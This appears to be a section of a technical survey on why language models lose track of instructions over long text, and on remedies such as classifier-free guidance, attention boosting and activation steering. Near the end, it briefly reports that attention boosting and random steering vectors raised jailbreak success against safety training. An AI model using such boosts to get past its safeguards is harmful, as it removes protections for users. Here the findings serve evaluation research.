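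Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which can put thousands of tokens between an instruction and the text it applies to. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 such models on 420 mathematics problems with one to three added constraints, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in 50.7% of its responses.

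Models followed instructions less well when their reasoning was longer, and Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction is further from the answer. Difficulty could also explain it, since harder problems lead to longer reasoning and might leave a model less able to follow an instruction about commas. Limiting the length of the reasoning is a better test because the problems stay the same. This improved adherence, but the models solved fewer problems. The limit also removes some of the reasoning behind the answer, so it does not isolate the effect of distance.

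On more ordinary requests, the length of the reasoning seems to matter little. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) compares each model's score with and without reasoning and correlates the difference with the number of reasoning tokens. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation was −0.07 on one set of instructions and 0.02 on another, and the correlations for most other models were also close to zero. Reasoning on these requests may be too short for distance from the instructions to have an effect.

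Reasoning can also help a model keep to an instruction. With reasoning switched on, Hermes-4 70B's average adherence in Camassa and Shiller's fixed-phrase tests rose from 2% to 68%, and GPT-5.2's adherence on full responses rose from 57% to 92%. The published reasoning from Hermes-4 repeats the instruction, sometimes word for word. This puts a copy close to the answer, which may more than make up for the distance that reasoning adds between the original instruction and the answer.

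*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. Because the weights and prompts are identical, the comparison separates the effects of reasoning from those of training, which comparisons between ordinary models and their reasoning versions can't do. Fu and colleagues found that training for reasoning lowered adherence to instructions, and some of that loss could appear even when the reasoning is short.

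Some instructions apply to a model's reasoning, such as an instruction to think in a particular language. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested models including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and each model followed such instructions in fewer than 25% of its reasoning texts. Compliance was lower on harder tasks. Rates this low suggest that the models mostly failed to follow the instructions from the start, so they are weak evidence that instructions lose influence as a model writes.

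### The number of instructions

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured the effect of the number of rules without a long conversation, by asking for a single short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Every prompt included the same five rules: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules required or prohibited particular words. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often an essay followed all of them.

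| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable, since an essay that breaks even one rule isn't perfect. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did when given ten, and its mistakes were independent, it would have written a perfect essay 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80. So each rule must also have become harder to follow. This could be partly due to the task, because dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short essay.

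The same load builds up when a user adds instructions during a conversation. In Canaverde and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell by 38% when three constraints applied from the start and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The second drop is larger partly because those conversations began with only one constraint, which is easier to follow.

Once all three constraints were in force, however, the models did worse if the constraints had arrived separately than if they had arrived together. If instructions lost influence with distance, the models should have done better, because two of the constraints were more recent. The replies written before a constraint arrived may act as contrary examples. Canaverde and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models have trouble combining instructions from different places.

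Eliav also checks whether length alone makes information inaccessible. The same five models answered questions about an invented world described in up to 512,000 tokens. At about 64,000 tokens, all five still retrieved at least 98% of the facts. Gamage's sessions used different models but were never much longer than half that, so Eliav's result makes it less likely that the rules in those sessions had become impossible to find.

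### Which designs isolate length

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: early and late rounds | Distance, the partner's text, the model's own mistakes | Instruction and probe question |
| Gamage: early and late reports | Distance, the model's own mistakes | Rules and final request |
| Gamage: with and without monitoring tools | Amount of unrelated text | Rules, user messages and number of turns |
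| Camassa and Shiller: few and many planted replies | Distance and number of contrary examples | Instruction |
| Canaverde and colleagues: one constraint, early and late turns | Distance, the user's text, the model's own mistakes | Constraint |
| Kruthof: "Continue" and pressure | The user's requests | Brief and number of turns |
| Wu, Hee and colleagues: 16K and 32K documents | Length and number of parts | Number of special instructions in the prompt |
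| Eliav: few and many rules | Number of rules | A single short essay |

Only Gamage's test with monitoring tools comes close to isolating the effect of length, and adding about 12,000 tokens of tools did little or no harm. But the test covered just two models, and neither was among those shown to follow the bullet ban less over time. Many chat systems also place tool descriptions at the top of the context, before the conversation. If that happened here, the tools added text that competed for the model's attention but did not move the rules further from the report.

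A better experiment would combine Gamage's rules with Camassa and Shiller's planted replies. Researchers would write obedient replies in advance, vary their number, and measure how often the model breaks the rule in its next reply. They would then repeat the test with disobedient replies of the same length. If the model broke the rule more often after more obedient replies, the increase would be hard to attribute to bad examples. The difference between the two tests would show how much bad examples add to the rule-breaking.

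## Guidance that amplifies the prompt in the output probabilities

If an instruction has too little effect on the next token, the most direct remedy is to multiply that effect. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) does this by exaggerating the difference between the predictions of the two runs that define the prompt gap, then sampling each token from the result.

### From images to text

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) began in image generation. An earlier technique used a separate classifier to push a half-finished image towards its label. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), Ho and Salimans removed the need for the classifier in 2022. Developers now typically hide the label in 10 to 20% of the training examples, so that a single model learns to generate images with and without a label.

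Sanchez and colleagues applied CFG to text without any special training, because a language model can already continue a text whose opening is missing. Their derivation favours texts that make the prompt c easy to guess:

p̂(text | c) ∝ p(text) · p(c | text)^γ

By Bayes' rule, p(c | text) is proportional to p(text | c) / p(text). Substituting this and working one token at a time, which is an approximation, gives

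log p̂(x) = log p(x | text so far) + γ · [log p(x | c, text so far) − log p(x | text so far)] + constant

The expression in brackets is the prompt gap, and the constant makes the probabilities sum to one. At γ = 0 the prompt has no effect, at γ = 1 sampling is ordinary, and higher values amplify the prompt's effect.

On LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, guidance with γ = 1.5 raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 74% to 81%. The previous record was 78%, held by a model with 540 billion parameters. Sanchez and colleagues also gave the chatbot GPT4All-J system prompts, such as one asking for a sad response, and had people compare its replies with and without guidance. At γ = 3, 75% of the votes favoured the guided reply for following the system prompt. The guided reply's relevance to the user's question didn't decline until γ reached 4.

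Guidance lowered some scores. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on trivia questions dropped from 56% to 53% at γ = 1.5, and the share of tasks a small programming model solved on the first attempt fell from 11.0% without guidance to 8.6% at γ = 2. Nearly all these tests used short answers or single replies, so they show that guidance can strengthen the influence of a recent prompt, but not that it can restore the influence of one from much earlier in a conversation.

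### When little of the gap is left

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and the instruction raises the probability of the wanted one from 0.30 to 0.60. With γ = 1.5, the formula gives each token this weight:

wanted: 0.60^1.5 / 0.30^0.5 = 0.85

unwanted: 0.40^1.5 / 0.70^0.5 = 0.30

Dividing 0.85 by the sum of the two gives the wanted token a probability of about 0.74. Later in the text, the instruction raises the same token only from 0.30 to 0.33. The same γ then gives about 0.35, and raising the probability back to 0.60 would require a γ of about 9.

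| | Without instruction | With instruction | With γ = 1.5 | γ needed for 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the text | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Later in the text | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 9 |

Under this formula, fixed guidance enlarges whatever influence the instruction still has but cannot restore influence that is gone, because if the gap is zero for every token, no value of γ changes the probabilities. A very high γ also amplifies accidental differences between the two runs. If the instruction happens to move the probability of some unrelated choice from 0.50 to 0.55, γ = 9 moves it to 0.86.

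Xiang's measurements give a rough idea of how quickly γ would have to rise to compensate. If the gap shrank at the same rate as a prompt offset with a decay exponent of 0.6, γ would have to grow about twelvefold between token 16 and token 1,024. But the gap may not follow the offset this closely.

Guidance is much more promising when the instruction still has a large effect but something else outweighs it. In the earlier example, an instruction to write in French raised the probability of a French token from one in 10,000 to only one in 20. If a single English token has all the remaining probability, guidance with γ = 2 would raise the French token's probability to about 97%.

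This happens in real image models. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that produce images token by token. When the models always chose the most likely token without guidance, they produced nearly uniform blocks of colour. The researchers then filled the first fifth of an image with one repeated token. The models repeated it in 55 to 75% of the remaining positions with a text description and in 52 to 75% without one. Both runs therefore favoured repetition, and most of the detail the description called for was in the difference between them. Ordinary CFG recovered this detail, while images made from the difference alone had too much texture.

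They also proved that this can happen in a well-trained model. In their simplified setting, a one-layer transformer learns images of a small object on a plain background. Without guidance it generates only the background, but with one fixed guidance strength it reproduces every image exactly. Instruction drift may be harder to fix, because the difference between the two runs can shrink as the text grows.

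### The text already written

The run without the instruction still includes all the text the model wrote with it, so a small gap between the two runs doesn't necessarily mean the model is following the instruction poorly. After a page of French, both runs predict more French, so guidance has almost no difference to amplify, even though the output needs no correction. Raising γ whenever the gap shrinks would therefore often be a mistake.

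Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in image captioning models in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*. Once a caption contains "Peanut bu", the model can complete "butter" without the image. They call this contextual pressure, and it can make the predictions with and without the image nearly equal at any point in a caption.

Guidance can also have a lasting benefit. If it makes the first sentence French, that sentence makes the following ones more likely to be French even at γ = 1. For an instruction that applies from the start, such as one to write in French, strong guidance might achieve more at the start than later. An instruction that first applies late in a conversation, such as the one about refunds, does not benefit in this way.

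### Choosing the second prompt

The second run can use a negative prompt, which describes what the output should move away from, instead of just deleting the instruction. In their GPT4All-J test, Sanchez and colleagues used the chatbot's default system prompt as the negative prompt, so guidance amplified only what their edited version had changed. *PREADD* (2023) describes a related method that multiplies the difference a prompt makes to the logits. A negative multiplier steers the text away from what the prompt asks for. To prevent bullet points, one could write a prompt that asks for them and steer away from it, instead of relying on the model to obey "no bullet points".

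In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested guidance on system prompts in five models. The default second prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Their strength setting is an added weight equal to γ − 1. The table shows strict accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits.

| Model | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
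| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3% | 70.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9% | 81.5% | 73.9% |

Every model improved at γ = 2, but at γ = 3 all except Llama did worse than without guidance. The wording of the system prompt also affected the gain. Across five versions of the same instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B gained between 1 and 12 percentage points at γ = 2.

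Stronger guidance helped more when the system prompt conflicted with the model's training to be helpful. Qwen-2.5-14B still answered 91% of school problems correctly when told to act as a student who is weak at mathematics. At γ = 3, its accuracy fell to 11%, as intended. But guidance also lowered its accuracy from 93% to 76% when it was told to act as a strong student.

In another test, Llama-3.1-8B had to answer questions in one field, such as medicine, and refuse all others. The choice of second prompt made a large difference:

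| Second prompt | γ | Refused off-topic questions | Accepted on-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18% | 99% | 1% |
| Default assistant | 2 | 61% | 73% | 15% |
| Default assistant | 3 | 81% | 44% | 30% |
| Assistant that answers everything | 4 | 63% | 96% | 5% |

Guidance amplified refusal in general when the second prompt was the default assistant. The more specific negative prompt mostly preserved answers to legitimate questions but did little against questions written to trick the model. Dong and colleagues conclude that guidance amplifies whatever signal the prompt gives, so it cannot make up for a prompt that leaves out what its author wanted.

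### The plausibility threshold

The formula gives extra weight to tokens whose probability with the instruction is many times their probability without it, even when both are tiny. Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of 0.0001 with the instruction and 0.0000001 without it, while a sensible token has 0.5 in both runs. At γ = 3, the nonsense token gets a weight of 0.0001³ / 0.0000001² = 100, while the sensible one gets 0.5.

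Many methods therefore exclude unlikely tokens before sampling. A common rule, also used in *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, removes every token whose probability in the ordinary prediction is below a tenth of the most likely token's. In this example the cut-off is 0.05, which removes the nonsense token.

The same plausibility threshold may prevent guidance from bringing back the right language once a conversation has slipped into the wrong one. In the example with French at 0.05 and English at 0.95, the cut-off is 0.095, so the rule excludes the French token, which guidance would otherwise have chosen 97% of the time.

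*DoubtLess* (2026) shortens a model's reasoning and uses another kind of filter. A second model makes two predictions, one when instructed to be brief and one when instructed to be verbose, and the method adds the difference between them to the main model's logits. The filter then allows only the main model's most likely tokens, up to a set total probability. The tokens that end the reasoning keep their original logits, so the main model still determines when the reasoning ends.

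### Separate strengths for the instruction and the rest of the prompt

A prompt often contains both an instruction and material to work on, so removing the whole prompt makes it unclear whether guidance amplifies the instruction or the material. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) examined this with questions about a passage. They either replaced the instruction, "Answer the question using the passage", with its opposite or swapped the passage for an unrelated one, and measured how much the log-probability of the model's own answer fell.

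Replacing the passage had a much larger effect, with a median ratio of 22 across six models. Context-aware decoding, an earlier method, contrasts the full prompt with the question alone. Lee and colleagues found that replacing the passage accounted for about 85% of that contrast's effect. If a system prompt contained a page of product information and a rule about tone, contrasting it with no system prompt might likewise amplify mainly the product information.

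However, averages over whole answers understate the directive's effect. When the passage contradicted a fact the model had memorised, replacing the directive lowered log-probability by a median of only 0.37 per token across models. But it shifted the log-odds between the passage's answer and the memorised one by 1.4 to 8.4, depending on the model. If the two answers were equally likely, even a shift of 1.4 would change the probability of the passage's answer from 50% to 80%.

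Their method, factorized contrastive decoding (FCD), gives the two parts separate weights:

score(x) = ℓ(x) + w_D · [ℓ(x) − ℓ_D(x)] + w_E · [ℓ(x) − ℓ_E(x)]

Here ℓ is the token's log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ_D is the value with the opposite directive, and ℓ_E is the value with an unrelated passage. These are added weights, so w = 1 in only one term corresponds to γ = 2. Tests on separate development questions led to w_D = 1.0 and w_E = 0.5. The results, averaged over the six models, were:

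| Method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| FCD | 67.4 | 75.5 |

On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding got wrong 7.1% of the questions that standard sampling had answered correctly, compared with 3.7% for FCD. One reason is that it favors words that are unlikely without the passage, so it doesn't favor answers the model already knows. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier, raised the overall score by only 0.2 points, so sharper predictions alone don't explain the improvement.

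In the test most relevant to instructions, the model had to end a well-known quotation with a new word. Ordinary sampling succeeded 66% of the time. Contrasting the output probabilities with those from a run that had no instruction raised this to 69%, and using a run that requested a different ending raised it to 72%. To strengthen a single rule in a system prompt, it may therefore be better to change that rule in the contrasting run than to delete the rule or the whole prompt.

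Generators of other media also use separate guidance strengths. *Joint Language Modeling for In-the-Wild Speech-Scene Generation with Distinct Token Representations* (2026) describes one for what a voice says and another for the surrounding scene.

### Amplifying recent text instead

Temporal guidance uses a similar formula but amplifies the effect of the latest text rather than the prompt. It compares the model's usual prediction with one that leaves out the most recent token or tokens. A small added module makes this second prediction from the model's earlier hidden states, which avoids a second full run of the model.

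The instruction is in both contexts, so most of its influence cancels out. After an accidental switch to English, this method would tend to raise the probability of words that fit the latest English token. It probably would not restore a fading instruction, and it might strengthen the text that competes with the instruction.

Even so, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's IFEval score from 15% to 27%. DoLa, a method that contrasts a model's late layers with its early ones, reached 26% on the same test. Neither method singles out the instruction, so a higher IFEval score alone doesn't show that a method works by amplifying the instruction. Both methods may help by suppressing repetitive or generic text.

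### Guidance that changes along the text

Favero and colleagues proposed strengthening guidance as a model writes. They compared the predictions of LLaVA, a model that describes images, with and without the image. The difference shrank as a caption went on, while the number of invented objects rose. The shrinking difference may not fully explain the rise, since captions probably mention the most obvious objects first and the difficult ones later.

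Their method, M3ID, assumes that the model's log-probability ℓ_c is a mixture of two others. One is ℓ*, from an ideal model that never loses the image, and the other is ℓ_u, the prediction without the image:

ℓ_c = e^(−λt) · ℓ* + (1 − e^(−λt)) · ℓ_u

The rate λ describes how fast the image's influence fades with the number of tokens t. Solving for the ideal prediction gives

ℓ* = ℓ_u + e^(λt) · (ℓ_c − ℓ_u)

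This is CFG with γ = e^(λt). To allow for contextual pressure, M3ID switches guidance off whenever the most likely token's probability is above a threshold, which was 0.3 in the best setting. The table shows how λ affected the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. The values of γ at token 50 are calculated from the formula.

| λ | γ at token 50 | Mentioned objects that were invented | Captions with an invented object | Real objects mentioned |
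|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1 | 8.0% | 17.8% | 53.5% |
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 7.3% | 17.4% | 53.7% |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 5.8% | 13.6% | 55.0% |
| 0.03 | 4.5 | 6.2% | 14.7% | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 7.2% | 16.3% | 45.5% |

When guidance grows too fast, the model starts to omit real objects that the text already makes likely. Favero and colleagues give the example of a dog on a leash. A person holding the leash is easy to predict without the image, so the model may leave the person out under strong guidance.

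The growing schedule did modestly better than a constant one. In the main comparison, 13.8% of captions from the 7-billion-parameter model contained an invented object with M3ID, 14.8% with a constant contrast and 17.5% with neither.

This schedule would not transfer directly to long text. At λ = 0.02, γ doubles every 35 tokens and passes 20,000 by token 500. A power law with an exponent of 0.6 would require only a fourfold increase between tokens 50 and 500. The confidence threshold would also switch guidance off once the model assigned high probability to tokens in the wrong language.

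Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *CRoPS* that the predictions with and without the image converge as the caption grows, because the run without the image still contains the caption so far. This leaves little to amplify. CRoPS therefore adds another run that lacks both the image and the most important text tokens, and gives the contrast with this run a growing weight, so the contrast no longer shrinks. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, 57% of captions contained an invented object under ordinary sampling, 47% with M3ID and 40% with CRoPS.

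This remedy carries a risk for instructions. A contrast that removes both the instruction and the model's own text would amplify the influence of both. If earlier replies had broken a ban on bullet points, the contrast could make further violations more likely.

Other work disagrees on whether guidance should get stronger or weaker during generation. *Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* (2025) lowers the strength as the audio grows, while one schedule in *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) raises it as more of an image becomes visible. The best schedule probably depends on whether the output so far can preserve the prompt's influence. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) avoids a fixed schedule by setting the weight at each step according to how much the image and the text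 influence that step. A similar measurement might help with instructions, but it would have to distinguish an instruction that has lost its influence from one that the text already satisfies.

### The cost of a second run

CFG roughly doubles the computation for each token, because the model processes two versions of the text. Sanchez and colleagues found that a guided model generally performed about as well as an unguided one of twice the size, which needs about as much computation. FCD needs three runs and took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. In a timing test, CRoPS took 652 seconds, compared with 215 for ordinary sampling.

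Some of the work in the two runs overlaps. Zhou and colleagues reused part of the first run's attention results in the second, which cut attention computation in their image models by about 25% with little loss of quality.

Guidance also requires access to the model's logits, so someone who receives only finished text from a company's service cannot use it. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that CFG is not widely used when running large language models. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, tested eight training-free methods on four models. Those that act on the output modestly improved safety and truthfulness, usually with little damage to other abilities. Few of the 27 papers they reviewed reported how much time or memory their methods used.

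## Boosting attention to the instruction and steering activations

Guidance can only enlarge the difference that the instruction still makes to the output. Attention boosting and activation steering act earlier, inside the model. Attention boosting makes the model take more information from the instruction's tokens. Activation steering adds a vector for the desired behaviour to the residual stream, whether or not the model attends to the instruction.

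### Split-softmax

Li and colleagues designed split-softmax to counter the fall in attention that they had measured. Let π be the share of a head's attention that goes to the system prompt. Split-softmax replaces π with π^k, where k lies between 0 and 1, by rescaling the attention weights:

weight of each prompt token × π^k / π

weight of every other token × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

The weights still sum to one. A smaller k gives a stronger boost. With π = 0.05 and k = 0.5, the prompt's share of attention rises from 0.05 to the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. Each prompt token's weight rises about 4.5-fold, and every other token loses 18% of its weight. The ratios between prompt tokens don't change, so a head that attended twice as much to one rule as to another still does.

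The boost is proportionally larger for smaller shares of attention. At k = 0.5, it raises a share of 50% to 71% and a share of 1% to 10%. This slows dilution but doesn't stop it. With the same k, if the original share falls a hundredfold as the text grows, the boosted share falls tenfold.

Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA2-70B-chat in 16-turn conversations, using five system prompts. To check whether it harmed the model's other abilities, they inserted questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at the fourth turn. Stronger boosts improved adherence but lowered the MMLU score. For the same drop in MMLU score, split-softmax improved adherence at least as much as guidance and repetition did.

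### A boost that grows with the text

Xiang turned the logit bias from the hidden-state experiments into a method for improving adherence by adding an adjustable strength s:

bias = s · ln(n / P)

Here n is again the number of tokens in view and P is the length of the prompt in tokens, so s = 1 gives the original bias. At s = 0.5, the bias multiplies each prompt token's weight, before normalisation, by the square root of n/P. If attention is otherwise even, a 50-token prompt then gets 19% of the attention instead of 5% in a text of 1,000 tokens, and 9% instead of 1% in a text of 5,000. Split-softmax with k = 0.5 gives similar results, 22% and 10%. The two methods differ more when attention is uneven, because split-softmax depends on the share of attention each head gives the prompt, while Xiang's bias depends only on length.

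Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. With s = 0.5, the proportion of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. These figures don't show where in the text the failures began, so some of the gain may come from outputs that would otherwise have started in English.

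A second test used the larger model in eight-turn conversations. In each turn, the user asked in English for the next chapter of a story. Xiang compared growing boosts with constant ones that had the same average bias.

| Boost | Conversations entirely in French | French in the last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 81–87% (range for all turns after the first) |
| Growing, s = 0.1 | 84% | 90% |
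| Constant, same average | 84% | 94% |
| Growing, s = 0.25 | 91% | 96% |
| Constant, same average | 88% | 94% |

Each row covers only 32 conversations, so the difference between 78% and 91% is four conversations. Xiang describes the gains as trends, not significant effects.

The growing boost had no clear advantage in the late turns, where it should have had one if the model stopped using French because the prompt's share of attention kept shrinking. A constant boost also did as well in the single-answer test with the same model. Xiang concludes that extra attention to the instruction helps, and that how the boost changes over time doesn't matter. This weakens the case that a remedy must cancel the decay itself, but the test could hardly have detected a modest advantage for the growing boost. With s = 0.25, that boost multiplies the prompt's weights by 1.8 when the text is ten times as long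 as the prompt and by 3.2 when it is a hundred times as long. A constant factor of about 2.5 would be close to both.

### Lost quality and instruction echo

Boosting attention to the prompt raises perplexity less when the prompt is relevant to the text. In a preliminary run with Pythia-160m, a full-strength boost raised perplexity by 14.0% on human-written text but by 8.3% on text the model had generated from the prompt. A system prompt is usually related to the conversation, so the increase in practice may be closer to 8.3%. However, Xiang didn't measure perplexity in the Qwen models, so the gains in French and the increases in perplexity come from different models.

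A boosted model may also write about its instruction as well as following it, which Xiang calls instruction echo. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write single answers of a set length, boosting raised the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because the test made the model keep writing after its story had ended.

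In the eight-turn conversations, where replies could end naturally, boosting increased echo mostly in the first reply, and late turns had no more echo than without a boost. At the higher strength, the first reply contained 12.9 words of leaked instruction per 1,000 with the constant boost and 8.6 with the growing boost. The constant boost acts at full strength from the first token, when the prompt still gets plenty of attention, so the growing boost may limit echo better even if it is no better for adherence. Replies were about 10% shorter with a boost, but no more repetitive.

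Steering a model's hidden states can cause a similar problem. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a test in which the system prompt required a reply to begin with "Hello" and the user asked for "Greetings". Pushing the model towards the system instruction produced the right opening word but a worse answer, which a program that checks only the first word would count as a success. The paper lists commentary on the task itself among the failures at high steering strengths.

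### Boosting only where attention falls short

*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) lets users mark the important parts of a prompt and set a minimum target for their share of attention. The method, SpotLight, checks this share in every attention head at each token. If the share is below the target, SpotLight adds ln(target / current share) to the marked tokens' logits; otherwise it does nothing. With a target of 10% and a current share of 2%, the marked tokens' weights rise fivefold before normalisation, which brings their share to 9.3%. For this target, a boosted share always ends up between 9.1% and 10%.

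In tests on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, SpotLight raised the average proportion of IFEval prompts for which a model followed every instruction from 43% to 51%. In conversations of five turns with five instructions, accuracy fell by 18.2% from the first turn to the last without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. For Granite 3.1 8B, SpotLight reduced the fall from 22.1% to 6.3%.

SpotLight kept at least 9% of every head's attention on the instructions throughout these conversations, yet about half the decline remained. The decline therefore can't be due only to the instructions' share of attention falling below 9%, and later requests may also have been harder.

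The evidence is mixed on whether boosting attention to instructions weakens a model's other abilities. SpotLight raised HotpotQA scores by 10%, but the researchers had marked the passages containing the answer, so the gain is little evidence of how other abilities change when a model attends more to a formatting rule. Higher attention targets made models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that looked harmful. Average response time on IFEval rose from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.0 to 5.3 seconds for Granite. The method also prevents the use of some common memory-saving techniques, and Venkateswaran and Contractor did not test it on long responses.

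### A constant boost, and the risk of ignoring the user

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces InstABoost, which adds the same bias B to the instruction's attention logits in every head and layer, whatever the length of the text. This multiplies the instruction's weights by a constant e^B before normalisation. The table applies the three methods' formulas to heads that give the instruction very different shares of their attention.

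| Original share | Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | SpotLight, target 10% | InstABoost, factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 22% | 9.5% | 21% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% | 83% |

SpotLight has the largest effect on heads that almost ignore the instruction, while InstABoost hardly affects them. Some of those heads presumably do unrelated work, such as keeping track of the user's question. Guardieiro and colleagues blame SpotLight's minimum attention share for a loss of relevance they saw in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They told the model to sound sad and asked how it defined art. With SpotLight's target set to 40%, the model described its sadness and never answered the question. With InstABoost at a factor of 19, it sounded sad and still talked about art.

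They compared these boosts with several activation vectors on 15 tasks. The table shows how often the model behaved as intended in four of the five task groups. The row for vectors gives the best vector's result in each group, so no single vector did this well overall.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Avoiding toxicity | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16% | 4% | 5% | 59% |
| Instruction alone | 86% | 69% | 64% | 63% |
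| Best activation vector | 59% | 53% | 48% | 59% |
| SpotLight | 79% | 93% | 58% | 58% |
| InstABoost | 93% | 88% | 62% | 63% |

InstABoost clearly helped with personas and emotions but not with toxicity or questions. In the fifth group, it raised the success rate of attempts to break the model's safety training from 0% to 59%. A boost strengthens the influence of any text it is applied to, so letting users mark their own text for boosting could make the model easier to misuse.

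Their theory also suggests that a constant boost will protect an instruction less in a long conversation. It treats the instruction and the rest of the context as sources of competing rules. If m instruction rules and k other rules apply at a given moment, the boost multiplies the push that the other rules need to override the instruction by roughly

(m · e^B + k) / (m + k)

With a boost factor of 10, this is 5.5 when there is one rule on each side and 1.09 when there is one instruction rule against 99 others. Guardieiro and colleagues did not test long conversations. Xiang's constant boost still seemed to work at eight turns.

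### Adding the instruction's effect as a vector

Activation steering doesn't depend on attention to the instruction. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) describes how to compute a vector from pairs of runs, one with an instruction and one without it:

v = average of (hidden state with the instruction − hidden state without it)

While the model writes, activation steering adds a multiple of a stored vector v to the residual stream, where v is the difference in activations between runs with and without the instruction. Guidance also amplifies the difference between two such runs, but that difference can shrink as the text grows, whereas v stays the same size.

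The paper reports that these vectors made models follow rules about format, length, and words to include or avoid, even when the prompt contained no written instruction. Using a vector along with a written instruction improved adherence further. Vectors from an instruction-tuned model also worked in its base model, sometimes better than the base model's own vectors. This suggests that the two models represent the instruction's effect similarly, and that instruction tuning makes the signal cleaner.

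*SAIF* (2025) builds the vector more selectively, using only the parts of the hidden state that respond to the instruction. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into many features, few of which are active at once. It compares runs with and without an instruction, such as a request to translate, and keeps the features that most consistently switch on when the instruction is present.

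Steering vectors can be unreliable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs had little effect, or the opposite effect, on others. Steering too strongly also damages the text. In Guardieiro and colleagues' sadness task, one common kind of vector produced a fluent answer at a strength of 0.4 but a loop of phrases about loss and grief at 0.6. They suggest that adding a vector can push hidden states outside the range that occurred in training, whereas an attention boost only reweights information already there.

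In the jailbreak tasks, a random steering vector succeeded 83% of the time, more often than any vector designed for the purpose. So a change in behaviour doesn't prove that a vector carries the intended meaning, because the vector may just have disrupted whatever produced the old behaviour.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes part of the damage to using the same steering strength throughout a text. Its method, DIRECTER, edits the stored keys and values that attention reads, and adjusts the strength at each step based on whether the resulting next token is still plausible.

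### Vectors in long conversations

A vector that acts with equal force at every token should be immune to dilution. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested this over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, using five concepts that the replies had to express. The first turn was an ordinary request, and the rest were follow-up questions that never named the subject. The results give the proportion of replies that expressed the concept and were also fluent:

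| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Simple added vector | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, the best earlier steering method | 52% | 37% |

The paper's own steering method overtook the system prompt by turn 20. The simple vector failed because the model began repeating itself. The paper connects such failures with caching, in which the model reuses the keys and values stored for earlier tokens. Those tokens already carry the steering, so each new token may receive it twice, once directly and once through attention. The researchers also chose the settings for every steering method on the first turn, where this build-up could not appear.

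Linear-AcT lost 29% of its initial success, and the system prompt lost 22%. Adherence can therefore fall even under a steady push on the hidden states, so a weakening instruction signal can't be the only cause. But the measure combines concept and fluency, so part of the decline may be a loss of fluency.

Two other studies are more favourable to steering. *DIAL* (2026) compared stating a concept once, in the first user message, with applying a trained steering module at every token. The module preserved the concept better in later turns, although it was trained only on single replies. When the user restated the concept at every turn, combining the prompt with steering worked best.

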